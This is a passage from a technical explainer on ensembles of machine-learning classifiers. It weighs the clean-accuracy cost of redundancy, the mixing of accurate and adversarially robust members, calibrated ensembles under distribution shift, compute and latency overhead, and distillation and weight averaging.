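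The gain depends on where the members' certificates overlap. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 images and three members, each of which is right and certified on 50. The vote is certified on 75 images if exactly two members cover each of them, but on only 50 if all three members cover the same 50. If no two members covered the same image, the vote would not be certified on any, because each image needs two certified votes. In their first experiments on real data, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to train members with the right amount of overlap.

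## What redundancy costs on ordinary inputs

Because most inputs are ordinary, even a small loss of clean accuracy can cause more errors than redundancy prevents. An ensemble loses clean accuracy when weak members outvote a strong one, or when training for robustness makes the members less accurate. An ensemble that avoids both problems still needs more computation than a single model, and it may answer more slowly or leave some inputs unanswered.

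### When a vote loses to its best member

In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models got 84.3% right, and the best single model got 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points above the models' average of 74.6%, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust. But someone with a few hundred labelled questions could have picked the best model, whose lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

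The paper attributes this to correlated errors, which clearly matter. With independent errors, a vote of 15 models this accurate would be right about 98% of the time. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and takes this to mean that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer nearly all of them. Luck alone could produce such a figure, as with the multiple-choice science questions described earlier. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions.

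The models' unequal ability also matters, since the weakest scored only 57.7%. Suppose a strong member with accuracy s votes with two weaker ones of accuracy t, on a two-class task with independent errors. The weaker members change the result only when both disagree with the strong one. This corrects an error on a share (1 − s)t² of inputs and causes one on a share s(1 − t)². The vote therefore beats the strong member only if

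s/(1 − s) < (t/(1 − t))².

Suppose one member of a three-member ensemble is right 90.5% of the time. If the members make errors independently, the other two must each be right more than 75.5% of the time for a majority vote to beat that member alone. If the other two always give the same answer, they decide every vote, so each must be right more than 90.5% of the time.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the weights for the best weighted vote described earlier. A plain vote of three beats its best member only if that member would hold less than half the total weight. A builder can use the weighted vote instead, but calculating the weights requires labelled data, which would also show which member is best.

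The traffic-sign ensemble's majority vote also scored slightly below its best network on clean images. But combining the earlier pair of almost equally accurate image classifiers gained about 7 points over the better one. Corso and colleagues attribute such gains to training the models differently, which makes them specialise in different parts of the data.

### Mixing an accurate member with a robust one

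Adversarial training can be expensive in clean accuracy, and it cost the DVERGE ensemble more than 8 points. An alternative is to make only one member robust and pair it with an accurate but fragile one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the two members' probabilities. If the robust member has weight a, the mixed probability of class i is

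(1 − a)gᵢ + ahᵢ,

where gᵢ is the accurate member's probability for that class and hᵢ the robust member's.

Suppose the robust member's answer is class y, and an attacker has complete control of the accurate member. The lead of y over a rival class i in the mix is

(1 − a)(g_y − gᵢ) + a(h_y − hᵢ).

The attacker can do no worse than set g_y to 0 and gᵢ to 1, which makes the first term −(1 − a). The answer therefore stays the same as long as the robust member's margin, h_y − hᵢ, is greater than

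(1 − a)/a

for every rival class. The margin has to be this large on the attacked image, since the attack affects the robust member too.

If a is 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. When the robust member gives y a probability of 0.85 and the rival 0.10, the mix gives y at least 0.51 and the rival at most 0.46, so y wins. When the robust member gives them 0.75 and 0.20, the attacker can make the rival win by 0.52 to 0.45. Raising a to 0.9 lowers the required margin to 0.11. If a is 0.5, the attacker can force a tie even when the robust member is completely certain of y. The condition is a certificate only if someone has proved that the robust member keeps this margin under every permitted change. For adversarially trained networks, builders can usually only estimate this by attacking the network.

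The same threshold determines how much the accurate member can help on ordinary inputs. If the accurate member is completely confident in a different class, it overrules the robust member whenever the robust member's lead over that class is less than (1 − a)/a. Mixing therefore works well if the robust member is confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that their robust network had an average margin of 0.77 when it was right under attack and 0.43 when it was wrong on clean images. The accurate network had an average margin of 0.998 when an attack fooled it, so its confidence under attack did not indicate whether it was right.

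The full method, adaptive smoothing, uses a third network to set the value of a for each image. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the mix had 80.9% clean accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the robust member and 91.4% for the accurate one. Under an attack that also targeted the third network, the mix scored 32.8% and the robust member 37.0%. The trade-off was worse with smaller members on CIFAR-10, where the mix gained 7 points of clean accuracy over the robust member but lost 10 points under attack. Attackers can also exploit the third network itself. When that network was trained on CIFAR-100 with only a weaker attack, the mix scored 23.8% under the strong attack.

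A later method needs no third network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, keep a fixed and change how the robust member expresses its confidence:

1. Replace the accurate member's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for all the others.
2. Standardise the robust member's raw class scores, push low ones towards zero and raise the results to a power. This widens large leads and shrinks small ones.
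3. Try 512 combinations of settings for the second step. For each, choose a so that, of the attacked images the robust member gets right, about 99% stay above the threshold.
4. Keep the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust member's errors on clean images above the threshold.

On CIFAR-100, this procedure set a to 0.986, which gives the robust member nearly all the weight. The accurate member still determines the prediction whenever the robust member's adjusted lead is below about 0.014.

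The table compares the mix with each member alone. The attack is a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mix, and the accurate members scored 0% under AutoAttack.

| Images | Accurate member, clean | Robust member, clean | Mix, clean | Robust member, attacked | Mix, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 75.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 41.8% |
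| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 59.6% | 58.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the mix recovers about half of the clean accuracy that the robust member gives up, and loses less than 1 point under attack. On the other two datasets, it recovers about a third. The developers ran these attacks themselves. When the attack followed the gradient through the confidence adjustment, the mix scored 43.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than its robust member. An attack that partly bypassed the adjustment lowered its score to 41.8%.

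Whether the mix is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-100, it is 8.3 points less accurate than the accurate member on clean images and 41.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the mix is a better choice than the accurate member only when attackers alter more than about 17% of the inputs. If an error under attack is a hundred times as harmful as one on a clean image, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. The mix makes fewer errors than the robust member alone unless attackers alter more than 90% of the inputs.

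The pair is less redundant than it looks. Under attack, the accurate member is almost always wrong, so the system depends on the robust one. The robust member also holds more than half of the ensemble's weight, which makes it a single point of failure if its parameters or input data are corrupted.

### Keeping accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Similarly, a model trained for distribution shift by avoiding cues specific to its training data often does better on new data but worse on familiar data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined such a model with a standard one. They divided each model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that its average confidence on familiar data matched its accuracy, and then averaged the two models' probabilities. The method needs no examples of the shifted data.

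These are average results for 11 natural shifts, such as new regions in satellite data or photographs in place of sketches.

| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Shift-robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

On average, the combination beat both members on both kinds of data. On ImageNet, it scored 82.0%, even though one member scored 81.7% and the other only 68.4%. A weak member does less harm in a calibrated average than in a vote, because the member is often unsure when it is wrong.

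Across all the tests, including three artificial shifts, omitting calibration lowered the average accuracy on shifted data from 74.7% to 73.1%. Choosing the members' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data lowered it further, to 72.1%, though accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. Weights that suit familiar data can therefore work poorly on shifted data, and a test on familiar data won't reveal the problem.

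The method did worse on the three artificial shifts, which reverse a misleading cue. In one, most waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, but in the hard test cases they appear against land. The standard models make confident mistakes on such cases, and calibration on familiar data can't correct them. Across the three shifts, the robust models averaged 83%, the standard models 61% and the combination about 75%, so adding a standard model lowered the average by roughly 8 points.

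A later paper, *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024), confirms the benefit but finds a remaining trade-off. It tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Further training on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 58.4% to 53.7%. Averaging the outputs of the original and further-trained models gave 82.2% on ImageNet and 60.2% on the shifted images. Among the weights tested, however, accuracy was highest on ImageNet with 50% of the weight on the further-trained model, and highest on the shifted images with 30%.

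They solve this by choosing the weight separately for each image. They collect the training images that the original CLIP got wrong and the further-trained version got right. If a new image resembles these, the further-trained version gets more weight. This raised accuracy on the shifted images to 61.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet was 82.3%.

### Computation, delay and unanswered inputs

The computation an extra member adds depends on its size. In *MixedNUTS*, adding an accurate network increased computation by 25% on CIFAR-10, where that network was relatively small, but doubled it on ImageNet. That computation could instead go to a single larger network. As described earlier, one wider network did as well as four small ones under distribution shift.

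Some older evidence favours ensembles under attack. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained two networks jointly, using attacks on their averaged output, and compared them with one adversarially trained network of about the same total size. On CIFAR-10, the pair had 87% clean accuracy and the single network 85%. Under a 500-step attack, the pair scored 52% and the single network 47%. Two networks adversarially trained separately also scored 47%, so the advantage came from joint training.

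The comparison may have underestimated the larger network. In a similar comparison, Bai and colleagues found that enlarging an adversarially trained network to match the size of their mix did not improve it, and they suspected that the training schedule no longer suited the larger size. Anyone comparing an ensemble with a larger network should therefore tune the training of both.

Joint training also makes the members less useful as spares. Grefenstette and colleagues tested the four members of a jointly trained ensemble individually and found clean accuracies of 49%, 64%, 69% and 79%, while the full ensemble reached 88%. The members evidently depend on one another, so a builder who wants the system to survive the loss of one should measure its accuracy with each member removed in turn.

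Running the members in parallel shortens the delay, but a system that waits for all of them is as slow as the slowest. If each of five members is independently late on 1% of inputs, at least one is late on 4.9%. A system that uses a majority vote can avoid most of this delay by answering as soon as three members agree. Running the full ensemble only when the first few members disagree, as in the smoothing experiments, saves computation but takes longer on difficult inputs.

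People have to spend time on the inputs that an ensemble leaves unanswered. In the earlier example of three healthy members, requiring unanimity instead of a majority means people have to check ten inputs for each error avoided. This is reasonable for medical scans, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

### Compressing an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one model to imitate the whole ensemble, which can reduce the computation at run time to that of a single model. Kumar and colleagues suggest trying this with their calibrated pairs. Bai and colleagues mention a later project that distilled an accurate classifier and a robust one into a single network, with impressive results but slow training.

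The distilled network may keep much of the ensemble's accuracy, but not its redundancy. If its weights become corrupted, no other member can outvote it. Operators can no longer use disagreement between members as a warning sign, and certificates based on counting votes no longer apply. The new network also isn't guaranteed to behave as the ensemble would on inputs unlike those used for distillation. A builder therefore has to repeat the shift and attack tests on the distilled network.

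The other approach is to average the members' weights into a single network. For the two versions of CLIP, this gave 82.5% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the shifted images, which was slightly better than averaging their outputs and took half the computation to run. Corso and colleagues describe another case, in which averaging models that shared their pretraining but were fine-tuned with different settings reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time.

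Weight averaging is much less reliable for networks that were trained separately, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Suppose each network adds the outputs of two units, and each unit outputs max(0, wx), where x is the input and w is the unit's weight. One network has weights of 1 and −1, and the other has −1 and 1, so both compute the absolute value of x. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and the combined network always outputs zero. Averaging the two networks' outputs would still give the absolute value of x.

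The same problem occurs in real networks. *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024) tested networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Even when done carefully, averaging the networks' weights worked only about as well as using a single network, on both familiar and shifted data. Aligning the networks' outputs and then combining them worked consistently better.

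*COOkeD* (2025) notes that weight averaging also requires members with compatible architectures, whereas an ensemble that combines outputs can pair a large model with a small one. Averaging may also add nothing if one member has already learned from the other. In *StarFT* (2025), averaging a fine-tuned model with the original CLIP did not improve accuracy on familiar data when the fine-tuning had already included distillation from CLIP.

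An averaged network, like a distilled one, leaves no separate members to compare. A builder who needs the savings in compute can still keep the original members and run them on a small sample of inputs. Disagreement among them can signal drift, but they can't correct the answers to inputs outside the sample.
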